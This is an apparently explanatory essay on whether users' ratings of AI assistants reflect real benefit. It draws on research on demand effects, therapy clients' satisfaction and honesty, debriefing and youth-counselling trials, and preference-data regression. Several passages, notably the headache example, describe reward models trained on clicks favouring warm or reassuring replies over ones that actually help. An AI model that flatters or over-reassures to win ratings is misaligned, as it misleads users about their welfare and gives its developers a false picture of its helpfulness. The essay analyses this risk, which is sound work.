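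A direct test would copy the tutor experiment. Everyone would have the same kind of chat with the same assistant, and researchers would randomly assign whether the assistant asked for a rating in the conversation or an unconnected organisation asked on a separate page. They would need far more than ten people per group. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, each group would need about 64 answers, and for a tenth of a standard deviation about 1,570. A popular assistant could collect that many in a day. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, the test would also need repeating, because ratings could fall over the years as people got used to assistants, even if the replies were just as good.

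### The interviewer's own invention

People's wish to please is easier to find when a person is asking. In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) carried out 450 interviews in Bangalore, India, in which people compared two pieces of technology. When the two were identical, participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed. When the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. Participants preferred the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

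If these figures are read as odds, about 71% of participants chose the local interviewer's version and 83% chose the foreign interviewer's, whereas an unbiased group would have split evenly. The result with the worse version weakens the explanation that participants reasonably assumed a researcher's own technology was better in some way they couldn't see. That assumption is a poor reason to prefer something with visible faults.

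The increase from 2.5 to five times is harder to interpret because the foreign interviewer differed from the local one in nationality, language and probably perceived status, and the translator added another person to the conversation. The Dell team advises researchers to pay more attention to this bias, especially when designing for disadvantaged groups.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns raters' choices into reward scores. At odds of 2.5 to 1, it gives two identical products scores that differ by 0.92, more than twice the gap in the earlier muscle question example. An ordinary side-by-side choice in a chat product is less exposed to this bias, because both replies come from the same company and the user normally doesn't know which one the company prefers. The bias could return if a label identified one reply as the new model's, or if a company's staff asked people to compare its assistant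 with a competitor's.

### Evidence that the effect is small in surveys

Large online experiments have found much less sign of a wish to please. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants and told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the treatment effects (the differences between the groups being compared). Even participants who were offered money to give the expected answers did not consistently do so. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that people have a limited ability to adjust their behaviour to match researchers' expectations.

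The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a less reassuring explanation for small demand effects, from a researcher named Sood. Online surveys get many careless answers, and participants who barely read the questions will not react to a sentence about the researcher's hopes either. This would make demand effects small in cheap online surveys, but not necessarily elsewhere. They may be larger when someone rates an assistant after spending an hour telling it about a divorce, because that person is probably paying attention.

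Another reservation, based on Orne's remark about obvious hints, is that Mummolo and Peterson told participants the hypothesis outright. Some participants may have resisted this cue while others went along with it. A subtler cue, such as a friendly tone or a familiar logo, may have a different effect.

Their result also concerns differences between groups. If politeness adds half a star to everyone's answer, a comparison between two groups remains correct, but the average a company advertises is half a star too high. Their findings are therefore consistent with those from Bangalore, where the cue favoured one of the two options and so distorted the comparison.

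Researchers disagree about how far such reassurance extends. In their review of the evidence from economics, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* is more cautious about studies that ask the same question before and after a treatment. A widely cited paper had largely dismissed worries about demand effects in these studies, but it relied on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Claims that a chat improved people's mood often depend on such before-and-after questions.

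### Putting a bound on politeness

Researchers who can't remove demand effects can still put bounds on their size. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, do this by deliberately pushing some participants towards a higher answer and others towards a lower one. Under certain assumptions, the answer people would have given without any pressure lies between the two results. The paper applies the method to 11 standard laboratory games in seven experiments with around 19,000 participants.

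A company could use the same method for a survey after a chat by randomly giving users one of three introductions to a five-star question. The first would mention that the team expects high ratings, the second would be neutral, and the third would mention that the team expects low ratings. The table shows invented averages for two versions of an assistant.

| Introduction to the question | Version A | Version B |
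|---|---|---|
| Team expects high ratings | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Neutral | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Team expects low ratings | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Without demand effects, version A's average would be between 3.9 and 4.3 stars, so the neutral survey's 4.2 might be up to 0.3 stars too high or 0.1 too low.

These cautious bounds do not establish which version is better. In the worst case for A, its true average is 3.9 and B's is 4.1, so A trails by 0.2 stars. In the best case, A's is 4.3 and B's is 3.7, so A leads by 0.6. If the company can assume that politeness affects both versions equally, A leads by 0.2 under every introduction. This assumption is plausible here because the introductions shift both versions' ratings by the same amount. It would be less plausible if B were much warmer and its users refused to rate it lower when invited to.

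The bounds also assume that people move in the direction of the hint, though some may do the reverse if they feel pushed, and that the deliberate hint is at least as strong as the cues already in the product. The paper's *Online Appendix* uses both weak and strong hints. Strong hints are more likely to exceed the existing cues, but they produce bounds that may be too wide to be useful. A company would also have to check that users finish the survey equally often under each introduction, since otherwise the groups would differ in who answered.

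Even narrow bounds would apply only to bias from users' wish to meet the team's expectations. The woman whose manager criticised her was sincerely comforted, so she might give five stars after any of the three introductions. Her rating would be free of demand effects but still a poor guide to how she was doing a week later.

### A private click and an answer to someone

These experiments suggest that the pressure to be kind depends on who seems to be asking. Nobody asks for most thumbs ratings, and a user who ignores the buttons under a reply disappoints no one. Of the situations tested, a private click most resembles the desktop experiments, in which the effect disappeared when Heyselaar used a larger sample. Politeness to an unseen researcher probably doesn't explain a large share of such clicks. Some users may still click to say thank you, much as Meta's users often end a chat with a heart.

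An assistant that asks "Did that help?" is closer to the tutor that asked about itself. The user has to reply to the same character that has just been kind to them, and "not really" may feel rude. The survey question in Claude Code, "How is Claude doing this session?", is somewhere in between, because it appears in the same product but refers to Claude in the third person.

The wish to please is more likely to bias answers given to a researcher than answers given to a computer, especially in a face-to-face interview with someone who built the product. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer. Clients who rate their own therapists face a related pressure. An anonymous online form run by an outside organisation should reduce the pressure to please, though participants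 who know the study is about a helpful new chatbot can still guess which result would please its makers.

A company should therefore be careful when it compares ratings collected in different ways. If it moves a question from an email into the chat and satisfaction rises, the increase may come from the new setting or from different people answering.

Politeness matters in training only if it raises the ratings of some replies, such as warm ones, more than others, because an equal increase for every reply cancels out. The woman might find it easy to give a thumbs-down to a dry list of steps for talking to her manager, but feel ungrateful giving one to a reply that had just told her she deserved a quiet night.

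## What psychotherapy clients' ratings measure

Psychotherapy is closely comparable to an assistant talking to people about their problems. Clients discuss a private difficulty with a therapist and may fill in a rating before leaving, but the result that matters, such as less depression or a calmer marriage, comes weeks or months later. Researchers have studied these ratings for decades, so they know much more about them than about thumbs-up clicks.

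Two differences limit the comparison between therapy clients and chat users. Politeness is likely to be a bigger problem in therapy, because a client usually has to face the therapist again next week, and criticism then has social consequences that a private click does not. Not knowing the outcome is likely to be a bigger problem in chat products, because a user may be rating a reply that is ten seconds old, while a therapy client has several sessions to judge and perhaps some weeks of living with the results.

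### The questionnaires

The Client Satisfaction Questionnaire asks clients how well a service met their needs, often at the end of treatment. The common version has eight questions scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 8 to 32. Schulte, Meier and Stirling (2011), in *Dual diagnosis clients' treatment satisfaction*, reviewed 27 studies of people with both a mental illness and a drug or alcohol problem. Thirteen of the studies used a standardised satisfaction measure, and 12 of those used this questionnaire or a modified version of it.

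Alliance scales are questionnaires about the working relationship between client and therapist. The short form of the Working Alliance Inventory has 12 items on whether the two agree on the goals of therapy and what to do in it, and whether they have an emotional bond. One of the items in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, a 2026 study of Filipino clients and therapists, is "I feel that ___ appreciates me". The Session Rating Scale takes under a minute. The client marks four lines, each worth up to 10 points, to rate the bond, the goals, the tasks and the alliance overall.

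Clients use symptom scales to rate their own lives, not the therapist. *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy* (Hiltunen, Kocys and Perrin-Wallqvist, 2013), a Swedish study of trainee therapists, used a 90-question checklist on physical and mental health over the past week and a depression scale covering the past three days. The Outcome Rating Scale, as described in *The first session is the one that counts*, has only four items, on which clients rate their own well-being, their close relationships, their work and friendships, and how things are going in general.

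A thumbs-up is closest to the Session Rating Scale, since both ask for a verdict on a conversation that has only just happened.

### Scores near the top

Most clients give high ratings. In the studies that Schulte and colleagues reviewed, average scores on the full satisfaction questionnaire ranged from 21.5 to 29.6 out of 32. The highest average, equal to 3.7 out of 4 per question, came from people with two serious problems at once. Users of the Session Rating Scale also expect high ratings. According to *Studying Physiological Synchrony in Couple Therapy through Partial Directed Coherence*, any total below 36 out of 40 could be a source of concern. A client who marks every line at 8 out of 10 scores only 32, though most people would consider that a favorable rating.

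When many answers are close to the maximum, a scale can no longer separate good from very good, which researchers call a ceiling effect. The satisfaction questionnaire has a maximum score of 32. Suppose that without this limit, half of one therapist's clients would give a score of 28 and the other half 36, while all of a second therapist's clients would give 30. The first therapist would average 32 and the second 30. With the limit, the clients who would have given 36 can only give 32, so both therapists average 30.

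Overall satisfaction rates can hide large differences in how satisfied clients are. In one comparison from the review, 88% of clients from a residential programme that treated both problems together said they were satisfied one month after discharge, against 85% from a programme that treated addiction only. But 46% of clients in the combined programme were "very satisfied", twice the 23% in the other. A thumbs-up button is an extreme case, because mild approval and deep gratitude produce the same click.

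High scores may be deserved, and Schulte and colleagues take them as a reason for optimism about treatment. They also report that the ten studies that measured satisfaction more than once found no significant change over time, although a later follow-up of one of them described a downward trend. Steady scores could mean that the care stayed good, but they would have been little use for telling when a particular client was getting better or relapsing.

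### What clients keep from their therapists

Some of the approval that therapists hear is insincere. In *Clients' Accounts of Resistance in Counselling* (Rennie, 1994), clients listened to a recording of one of their own counselling sessions and recalled their moment-to-moment thoughts. Some had been resisting the counsellor because they had mixed feelings about the counsellor's whole approach. In a companion paper on what Rennie called client deference, clients described holding back criticism, worrying about the therapist's self-esteem and trying to do what they thought the therapist expected.

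Later interview studies describe much the same thing. A patient in *Covert therapeutic micro-processes in non-recovered eating disorders with childhood trauma* said of one session, "I'm actually sitting there lying", and explained that she was trying to please the therapist and say what she was supposed to. New clients in *Opening Up* felt that they had to be a good client and to benefit from therapy, which is close to what Orne found in volunteers for experiments. These studies show what deference is like for the client, but they can't show how common it is, since they involve few people, some chosen because treatment had not worked.

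Blanchard and Farber surveyed 547 therapy clients online. Of these, 93% said they had lied to their therapist about something, and 72.6% had lied about therapy itself. Common lies included making excuses for lateness or missed sessions, pretending to like the therapist's comments or suggestions, and pretending that therapy was more effective than they felt it was. According to SimplePractice, which sells software to therapists, 29% of respondents admitted to each of the last two. Typical reasons were politeness and not wanting to upset the therapist.

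The 93% sounds worse than it is because the survey offered 58 topics, as Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists* explains, and counted anyone who had lied even once about any of them at any point in therapy. The 29% is more relevant here, but it also includes people who pretended only once. A second survey, of 798 clients, asked about continuing dishonesty, and 20% said they were regularly dishonest about their real reactions to what the therapist said. *Deception in psychotherapy* surveyed 91 people. Most had deceived a therapist, mainly with white lies, but they were less likely to lie to a therapist than to a stranger.

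All of these figures depend on people telling an anonymous researcher what they had hidden from their therapist. This is some evidence that the same person will answer more frankly when the helper won't see the answers.

Clients also conceal things for reasons other than politeness, which may not be their main motive. The most common lie in the larger list, at 54%, was about how bad the client felt. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two large online samples about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% in one sample and 40.0% in the other had kept at least one from their clinician. Over 70% of those who kept quiet gave embarrassment as a reason, and more than half did not want to be judged or lectured. Politeness inflates clients' ratings of the therapist,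 and embarrassment also skews what the therapist hears by making the client's condition look better than it is.

### An experiment on who sees the form

Clients who lie to their therapist in conversation may still answer a form honestly. Reese, Gillaspy and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The Influence of Demand Characteristics and Social Desirability on Clients’ Ratings* with 102 clients at two sites. The clients completed the Session Rating Scale after each of their first three sessions. A random third filled it in with the therapist present and discussed the answers straight away. Another third filled it in alone, knowing that the therapist would discuss it with them at the next session. The rest filled it in alone, and the therapist never saw it.

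The scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. They were unrelated to a measure of social desirability but correlated with an established alliance scale, as they should if clients were describing the relationship. Reese and colleagues concluded that neither the therapist's presence nor knowing that the therapist would see the scores had inflated them.

This experiment is the best available evidence on the point because it used real clients and randomly varied the pressure that people worry about. Its main limitation is its small sample. With about 34 clients in each group, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and combining three sessions improves on that only somewhat. The rating scale's ceiling may also have hidden an effect, since a client who already gives 38 out of 40 in private can't rate much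 higher with someone else present.

This result can be reconciled with the surveys in two ways. A client can say "that's helpful" to keep a session moving and still fill in the form honestly, because clients are asked for criticism on the form but not in the conversation. Alternatively, clients in all three groups may have been equally generous in their ratings. Even those who answered in private were rating someone they would meet again, and the experiment could detect generosity only if it depended on who saw the form.

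Other evidence on social desirability is mixed. In *Social Desirability, Formation of the Therapeutic Alliance, and Dyadic Adjustment* (2012), a thesis on couples therapy, men more inclined to present themselves well gave higher alliance ratings, but women with the same inclination did not. Little research has examined what clients have in mind when they fill in these forms. Watson-Gaze (2017) interviewed clients to find out in *Clients’ Perspectives of the Working Alliance Inventory*.

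### How well ratings track recovery

Satisfied clients tend to improve more. Schulte and colleagues found that satisfaction was generally linked to other measures of how treatment went, and Hiltunen and colleagues cite an earlier Swedish study in which clients whose symptoms fell further were more satisfied. Attkisson and Zwick's 1982 study of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire is the usual reference for the strength of this link. They found a correlation of about 0.35 between satisfaction and symptom reduction, both reported by clients roughly a month into treatment.

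A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so 0.35 is modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 61% of clients in the more satisfied half would also be in the half that improved more, compared with 50% if satisfaction and improvement were unrelated.

Researchers have much more data on the alliance. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues, combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 with treatment outcome. By the same calculation, 59% of clients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome. The evidence for the association is solid, but the association is far too weak to predict how any one client will do.

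Part of such a correlation can arise because the same person supplies both ratings, a problem known as shared-method inflation. Some people answer every questionnaire cheerfully and others gloomily. Suppose clients' general cheerfulness correlates 0.5 with their alliance ratings and 0.5 with their ratings of their own improvement, and nothing else connects the two. The two ratings will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, even though the alliance doesn't affect recovery.

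The risk is greatest when all the evidence comes from one form. In *Development of a measure quantifying helpful psychotherapy interventions*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2022) produced a scale on which Chinese clients rate how far their therapist did helpful things. They supported its validity by showing that its scores rose with scores on two alliance scales and with satisfaction. Since clients supplied all of these ratings, a general liking for the therapist could produce these correlations by itself. The correlations therefore don't show that the rated behaviour helped anyone.

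Flückiger and colleagues found that the link between alliance and outcome held whether clients, therapists or outside observers did the rating, so having the same person rate both can't fully explain it. It is harder to tell whether a good alliance causes improvement or improvement strengthens the alliance. A client who is already sleeping better by the fourth session has good reason to think well of the therapist, and an alliance rating from that week would predict a good outcome even if the alliance had not caused it.

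Anonymous ratings can encourage honesty, but they also make the link between satisfaction and symptoms harder to study. Hiltunen and colleagues had clients fill in the satisfaction questionnaire anonymously and post it to a secretary, so the trainees never saw the answers. This was a sensible precaution against politeness, but researchers can't easily match an anonymous form to a particular client's symptoms. The trainees handled the symptom forms themselves. Clients were very pleased with the therapy, and seven of the nine kinds of symptom on the checklist fell significantly. However, the study had no control group, and people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. For this reason, researchers have had to test treatments such as debriefing after trauma against controls.

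Clients can sincerely give a high rating even if therapy has not worked. Carrington (2022) reviewed 21 studies of people who did not respond to psychotherapy, an estimated 14% to 56% of clients. Simply Psychology's *Understanding Non-Response In Psychotherapy*, which summarizes research on this group, describes clients who made little progress but stayed because they felt validated, liked the therapist or hoped things would change. They got something of value, so a high rating of the relationship would be accurate. It would mislead only someone who read it as a report of recovery. The woman with the angry manager is in a similar position when she clicks thumbs-up.

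### Asking about symptoms again and again

The best argument for trusting what clients report comes from routine outcome monitoring. Clients fill in a short symptom questionnaire at every session or every few sessions, and the therapist sees how the scores change. Many systems automatically compare the scores with the usual course for people who started at a similar level, and warn the therapist if a client is falling behind.

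Researchers can test whether clients' answers are mostly politeness by having every client complete the questionnaire and randomly choosing which therapists see the results. If the answers were mostly politeness, sharing them would not help clients. Michael Lambert (a psychologist, not the Lambert who wrote the RLHF textbook) and colleagues published an early trial with 609 clients in 2001. Among the small group who were not responding to treatment, twice as many improved reliably when their therapists received the scores as when they did not, and a third as many had got worse by the end.

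Across the whole literature the benefit is smaller. De Jong and colleagues (2021) combined 58 studies and found that feedback reduced symptoms by an extra 0.15 standard deviations on average. A client whose therapist saw the scores would therefore have about a 54% chance of doing better than one whose therapist did not. An earlier review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found no clear effect on symptoms. Many trials also measure success with the same questionnaire the therapists see, which could encourage therapists to concentrate on what it covers. The effect is probably real but small, and its size depends on how therapists respond to warnings and how truthfully clients answer.

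A symptom questionnaire has two advantages over asking whether a session was good. When asked "How did you sleep this week?", a client can report sleeping badly without criticising the therapist. The question also covers several days, so the relief a client feels right after a session affects the answer less, especially if the client answers before a session.

Measuring distress repeatedly also helps, because researchers can compare each client's scores over time. If a client always understates distress by 5 points on a scale where higher is worse, true scores of 30 in January and 20 in April become 25 and 15, and the improvement is still 10 points. Satisfaction ratings have no such baseline, because nobody can rate a session before it has taken place.

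The subtraction works only if the error stays the same, and in therapy it may change. The Refinery29 writer played down low points at first and became more honest as trust grew. If the client in the example hides 6 points in January and nothing in April, the scores are 24 and 20, and a 10-point recovery looks like 4. If the client is instead frank in January and hides 5 points in April out of gratitude, the same recovery looks like 15.

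A company could use the same method by asking the woman how she had slept and whether work was frightening her, once before she described her problem and again a week later. If she reported sleeping badly both times, the company would know that she still had trouble sleeping, which her thumbs-up did not show, but it would not know whether the reply was to blame.

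## Trials of treatments that clients praised

The woman with the angry manager might have slept just as badly after any reply, or even worse after none. Researchers distinguish between these possibilities with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives help and who goes without. The group that goes without, called the control group, provides the best estimate of how the helped group would be doing without help.

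Satisfaction scores rarely come with a comparison group. A few evaluations of counselling and support programmes have had both, and in several well-known ones, people were pleased with help that had no measurable benefit.

### An hour with a midwife

Debriefing is usually a single conversation, soon after a distressing event, in which a person goes over what happened with a sympathetic listener. By 2000, 36% of the health trusts that answered a survey in England and Wales had formal arrangements for debriefing women after childbirth, and another 26% planned to introduce them.

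*Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) tested the practice at a large Melbourne hospital. The researchers recruited 1,041 women who had given birth by caesarean section, forceps or vacuum extraction, because earlier research had found more depression after such births. All of them received a pamphlet on where to find help. Half were also offered up to an hour with an experienced midwife before they went home, to talk about whatever concerned them.

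Six months later, 88% of the women returned a postal questionnaire. Among those in the debriefing group who rated the session, 43% called it very helpful, 51% helpful and 6% unhelpful. There was no sign in the other answers that the session had helped.

| Six months after the birth | Debriefing | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as probably depressed | 17% | 14% |
| Said depression had been a problem since the birth | 28% | 22% |
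| Score for coping with daily roles despite emotional problems (higher is better) | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Very happy with their hospital care | 29% | 28% |

The odds of scoring as depressed were 1.24 times as high in the debriefing group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.77. That interval corresponds to a range from about two fewer cases per 100 women to about eight more. Small and colleagues had hoped to cut depression by a third, but these figures make a benefit that large very unlikely.

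The trial found some signs of harm but did not establish it. The debriefing group had worse average scores on seven of eight health scales, but only one difference was statistically significant, and one such result among eight scales can easily arise by chance. For women's own reports of depression, the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.00 to 1.86, which barely includes 1, the value for no difference. The researchers also telephoned women who hadn't returned the questionnaire and learned of eight more with depression. Six of them were in the standard care group, so counting all eight would narrow the gap between the groups.

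*Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth* (Small, Lumley and Toomey, 2006) reports a postal follow-up of the women four to six years after the trial. It found no significant difference between the groups in depression or general health and described the result as reassuring, but only 51% of the women replied. Among those who had scored as depressed at six months, 43% of the debriefing group and 52% of the standard care group replied. The difference between those rates could be chance, but the follow-up missed about half of the women who mattered most to the question of harm.

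The women gave their opinion of the session after six months, so it was not an immediate self-report. Any first relief had had plenty of time to fade, and 94% still considered the session helpful. But even after seeing how things turned out, people can't see how they would have turned out without the treatment.

Gratitude is also a poor explanation for the lack of benefit. *A midwife led debriefing session after operative childbirth*, a summary for clinicians, notes that the trial was unblinded, so the women knew whether they had been debriefed. Any wish to be kind to the midwives should have made the debriefed women's depression scores look better.

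Questions about satisfaction may be more useful when both groups can answer them. Both groups in the last row of the table were about equally happy with their hospital care, whereas no such comparison was possible for the session because only one group could judge it. A company could withhold a new feature from a randomly chosen group of users, then ask all its users how well they were coping with a problem. It would learn more this way than by asking only the users with the feature whether it had helped.

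### Other trials of debriefing

The Melbourne midwives had no script, but *Stress debriefing after childbirth* (Priest, Henderson and colleagues, 2003) tested a structured form of debriefing in a trial of 1,745 women in Perth who had given birth to healthy babies. A trained midwife took each woman in the debriefing group through a standard series of stages, which included discussing what had happened and what she had thought at the time, and stressed that her reactions were normal. Sessions lasted from 15 minutes to an hour.

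Two-thirds of the women who were debriefed rated the session moderately or greatly helpful, while 23% found it minimally helpful and 10% not helpful at all. Over the following year, 17.8% of the debriefing group and 18.2% of the control group had depression. Priest and colleagues obtained at least some follow-up information on 99% of the women in the trial, and psychologists who did not know who had been debriefed interviewed 482 of them. The researchers also found no harm from debriefing. They suggest that the session may still have played a part in how women came to terms with the birth, which would make the favourable ratings reasonable even though the session did not prevent depression.

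Small and colleagues' later paper lists six trials of debriefing after childbirth, four of which found no benefit. The two smallest found one, but depression was unusually common in their control groups. One of these two trials measured distress only three weeks after the birth, and Small and colleagues suspect that women who weren't debriefed were disappointed and so reported feeling worse. If so, self-report would have made debriefing look more effective than it was.

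The other small trial accepted only women who had been seriously frightened during labour. *Effectiveness of midwife-led brief counseling intervention on post-traumatic stress disorder* later tested the same approach on 90 women after traumatic births, with one session in person and another by telephone four to six weeks later. After three months, the counselled women had improved more on post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety. So counselling from a midwife may well help women who are already in distress, particularly if she follows up, even if offering one session to everyone does not help.

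Debriefing has done no better after other kinds of trauma. Small and colleagues report that the first systematic review of single-session debriefing found no evidence of benefit. One trial in that review found significantly more post-traumatic stress disorder among debriefed burn patients 13 months later, and a trial with road accident victims found worse outcomes in the debriefed group after three years. These are few trials, and most others found neither benefit nor harm.

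### Better service at Fort Bragg

In the evaluation of children's mental health services at Fort Bragg, a US Army post, parents rated two competing services. This makes it closer to a company's A/B test than a debriefing trial is, because only one group in a debriefing trial can rate the session.

The Army paid for a coordinated system at Fort Bragg in which case managers matched children to a wide range of services. Evaluators compared it with ordinary care at two other posts, following 984 children aged 5 to 17. *More of What?*, a 1997 commentary on the results by Weisz, Han and Valeri, reports that Fort Bragg parents gave significantly higher ratings than the other parents on all nine questions about outpatient treatment. But Fort Bragg showed no advantage on standard measures of the children's symptoms and daily functioning. Children there improved substantially, but slightly more children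 improved reliably at the comparison posts. The coordinated system greatly reduced hospital stays but cost 70% more per child.

An analyst who saw only the parents' ratings, or only the results for the Fort Bragg children, would have chosen the Fort Bragg system. Weisz and colleagues suggest that, without the evaluation, funding might have continued indefinitely at $17 million a year and spread to other sites.

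The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because families were not assigned to posts by chance, and some unmeasured difference between families at different posts could have hidden a benefit. There was also no untreated group, so the results concern the added value of the coordinated system and can't establish whether treatment at any of the posts worked. Weisz and colleagues say care may have been excellent everywhere, leaving no room for improvement, but they doubt this.

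The parents may have accurately answered the questions they were asked, like therapy clients who value a therapist without recovering. Easier access and a helpful case manager make life better for a family with a troubled child.

### Boys who remembered their counsellors

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study followed its participants for far longer. It began in the 1930s with boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas of two Massachusetts cities. Psychologists paired boys with similar health, temperament and home lives, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) report in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* that counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and advised their families. The other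 boys received no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the 1970s, researchers traced the men again, now in their forties, and asked what they thought of the programme. McCord (1990), in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*, reports that two-thirds of those who answered said it had been helpful. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, two people who helped trace the men say the men spoke warmly of their counsellors. Some called the programme "one of the best things that happened in my life", and some volunteered that they would have gone to prison without it.

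The coin toss makes it possible to check such claims, at least on average. According to the project's website, Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the treated men fared no better than the others on any outcome. They were significantly more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, a stress-related disorder or unsatisfying work, and to have died before 35. Among men who had committed any crime, the treated men were also more likely to have committed several. McCord concluded that neither the people who gave the treatment nor those who received it were good judges of its effects.

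The lack of benefit is more certain than the harm, because the researchers compared many outcomes and the two earlier follow-ups had found no harm. Welsh and colleagues checked death records 72 years after the programme ended and found no significant difference in how many men had died, how early or from what causes. They studied only deaths, so their results do not change McCord's findings on drinking and mental illness.

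An individual man could still have been right that his counsellor helped him. An average effect of zero can combine people who were helped with others who were harmed, and no trial can show what one boy would have done without the visits. But if two-thirds of the men had been helped, these averages would mean that the rest had been badly harmed.

### Why help that does nothing can seem to work

Many problems get better by themselves, but people judge help by comparing their lives before and after it, so they may credit help that made no difference. In the Perth trial, a typical episode of depression lasted 24 weeks in the debriefing group and 22 weeks in the control group. A woman who had recovered after a debriefing could reasonably credit the kind midwife, although women without a debriefing recovered about as fast.

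People who seek help at their worst are likely to score better the next time they are assessed, even without any lasting recovery. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Weisz and colleagues offer it as one explanation for why people who are referred to clinics but never treated often improve.

Suppose each person's weekly distress score follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 4. People ask an assistant for help only in weeks when they score above 14, so their average score in those weeks is about 16. If the assistant has no effect and researchers measure the same people again in an unrelated week, their scores will average 10, and 92% of them will have improved. With a control group chosen in the same way, the researchers would see both groups fall by about 6 points and conclude that the assistant had no effect.

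Effort can also raise people's opinion of a treatment. In a 1959 experiment, Aronson and Mills had some women read embarrassing sexual material aloud before they could join a discussion group. These women rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than women who had faced a mild test or none. Psychologists call this effort justification. People who have gone through a lot for something are reluctant to conclude that it was worthless. This could affect how someone rates months of therapy or hundreds of hours of confiding in a chatbot, but it probably has little effect on a thumbs-up after a two-minute chat.

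Gratitude is a simpler reason. A boy with few reliable adults in his life might well stay grateful for decades to a counsellor who turned up every fortnight. His gratitude would be sincere, unlike the polite lies clients sometimes tell their therapists, so making a questionnaire anonymous would not remove its effect on his answers.

### Relief now and doubt later

Some effective treatments feel unpleasant at first. In exposure therapy, people gradually face what they fear without their usual means of escape. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who fears germs might touch a public tap and then not wash their hands. Their anxiety rises, sometimes sharply. With practice, they learn that they don't get the illness they feared, and that the anxiety is bearable and passes even if they don't wash.

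In a 2005 trial by Foa and colleagues with 122 adults, 62% of those assigned to this treatment had responded after 12 weeks, compared with 8% of those given a placebo pill. Clients would probably have rated the treatment less favourably if asked while their hand was still on the tap. But clients who understand the purpose may rate even a frightening session well, and discomfort alone doesn't show that a treatment works.

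Reassurance can follow the opposite pattern. A man worried about a headache asks whether it could be a brain tumour, hears that this is very unlikely, and feels better. The relief rewards him for asking. Soon he wonders whether he described the pain properly, so he asks again. Because he always gets an answer, he never finds out that the doubt would have faded without one.

Lucock and colleagues (1997) measured worry in 60 patients whom a doctor had reassured after a stomach examination. Worry fell immediately after the conversation. Among patients who were generally anxious about their health, it had risen again by the next day and remained higher over the following year. Patients with little health anxiety mostly stayed reassured, so for them an immediate rating would have been a fair guide to how they felt later.

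An assistant can answer the man with the headache at any hour and as often as he likes. If he asks ten times in a week and clicks thumbs-up each time, the company records ten successes, even though his repeated asking is a sign that his worry keeps returning. A reply that answered him once and then helped him leave the question alone might get a thumbs-down. A reward model trained on his clicks would score further reassurance above that reply.

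### How unusual these cases are

The debriefing, Fort Bragg and Cambridge-Somerville studies are famous partly because their results were surprising. A treatment that clients like and that also works gets less attention, so these examples can't show how often clients praise treatments that don't help. Satisfied therapy clients tend to improve somewhat more than dissatisfied ones. Weisz and colleagues cite more than 300 studies of focused treatments for children, in which the average benefit was a substantial 0.77 standard deviations. In the few studies of ordinary clinical practice, however, the effects were small to negligible.

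The debriefing and youth programmes also tried to prevent problems that many participants would never have had. In Melbourne, 86% of the women who received standard care did not score as depressed at six months. Debriefing could therefore have protected only a limited number of women, while many more could have felt well afterwards and given it some of the credit. By contrast, when someone asks an assistant for help with a problem they already have, a useful answer could make a visible difference.

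The published results of these trials are for whole groups, so they don't show whether the women who called debriefing very helpful later did better than the 6% who called it unhelpful. Ratings might therefore have been higher for better sessions, even though debriefing didn't prevent depression on average.

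## What raters reward in preference data

The trials of debriefing and counselling followed people for months or years, but it is hard to tell from their results why anyone gave a particular rating. Preference datasets are better for that because they contain thousands of choices between replies, with the full text of each, so researchers can look for what the chosen replies have in common.

### From choices to features

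Suppose the woman with the angry manager had seen two replies and picked the one that took her side over the one that asked what the manager had said. She may have picked it because it agreed with her, because it was kinder or because it was longer. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a single choice, but they can from thousands.

Analysts start by labelling each pair. For every feature, such as length or truthfulness, they record +1 if the first reply has more of it, −1 if the second does and 0 if there is no difference. A program can count words, and a language model usually labels the rest. The analysts then use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict the choices:

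P(first reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...)))

Each f is a feature's label and each w is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between two scores split into parts. A reply with a feature weighted 0.24 has a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal reply. Simply counting how often longer replies win would attribute the effect of facts to length, because longer replies also tend to contain more facts.

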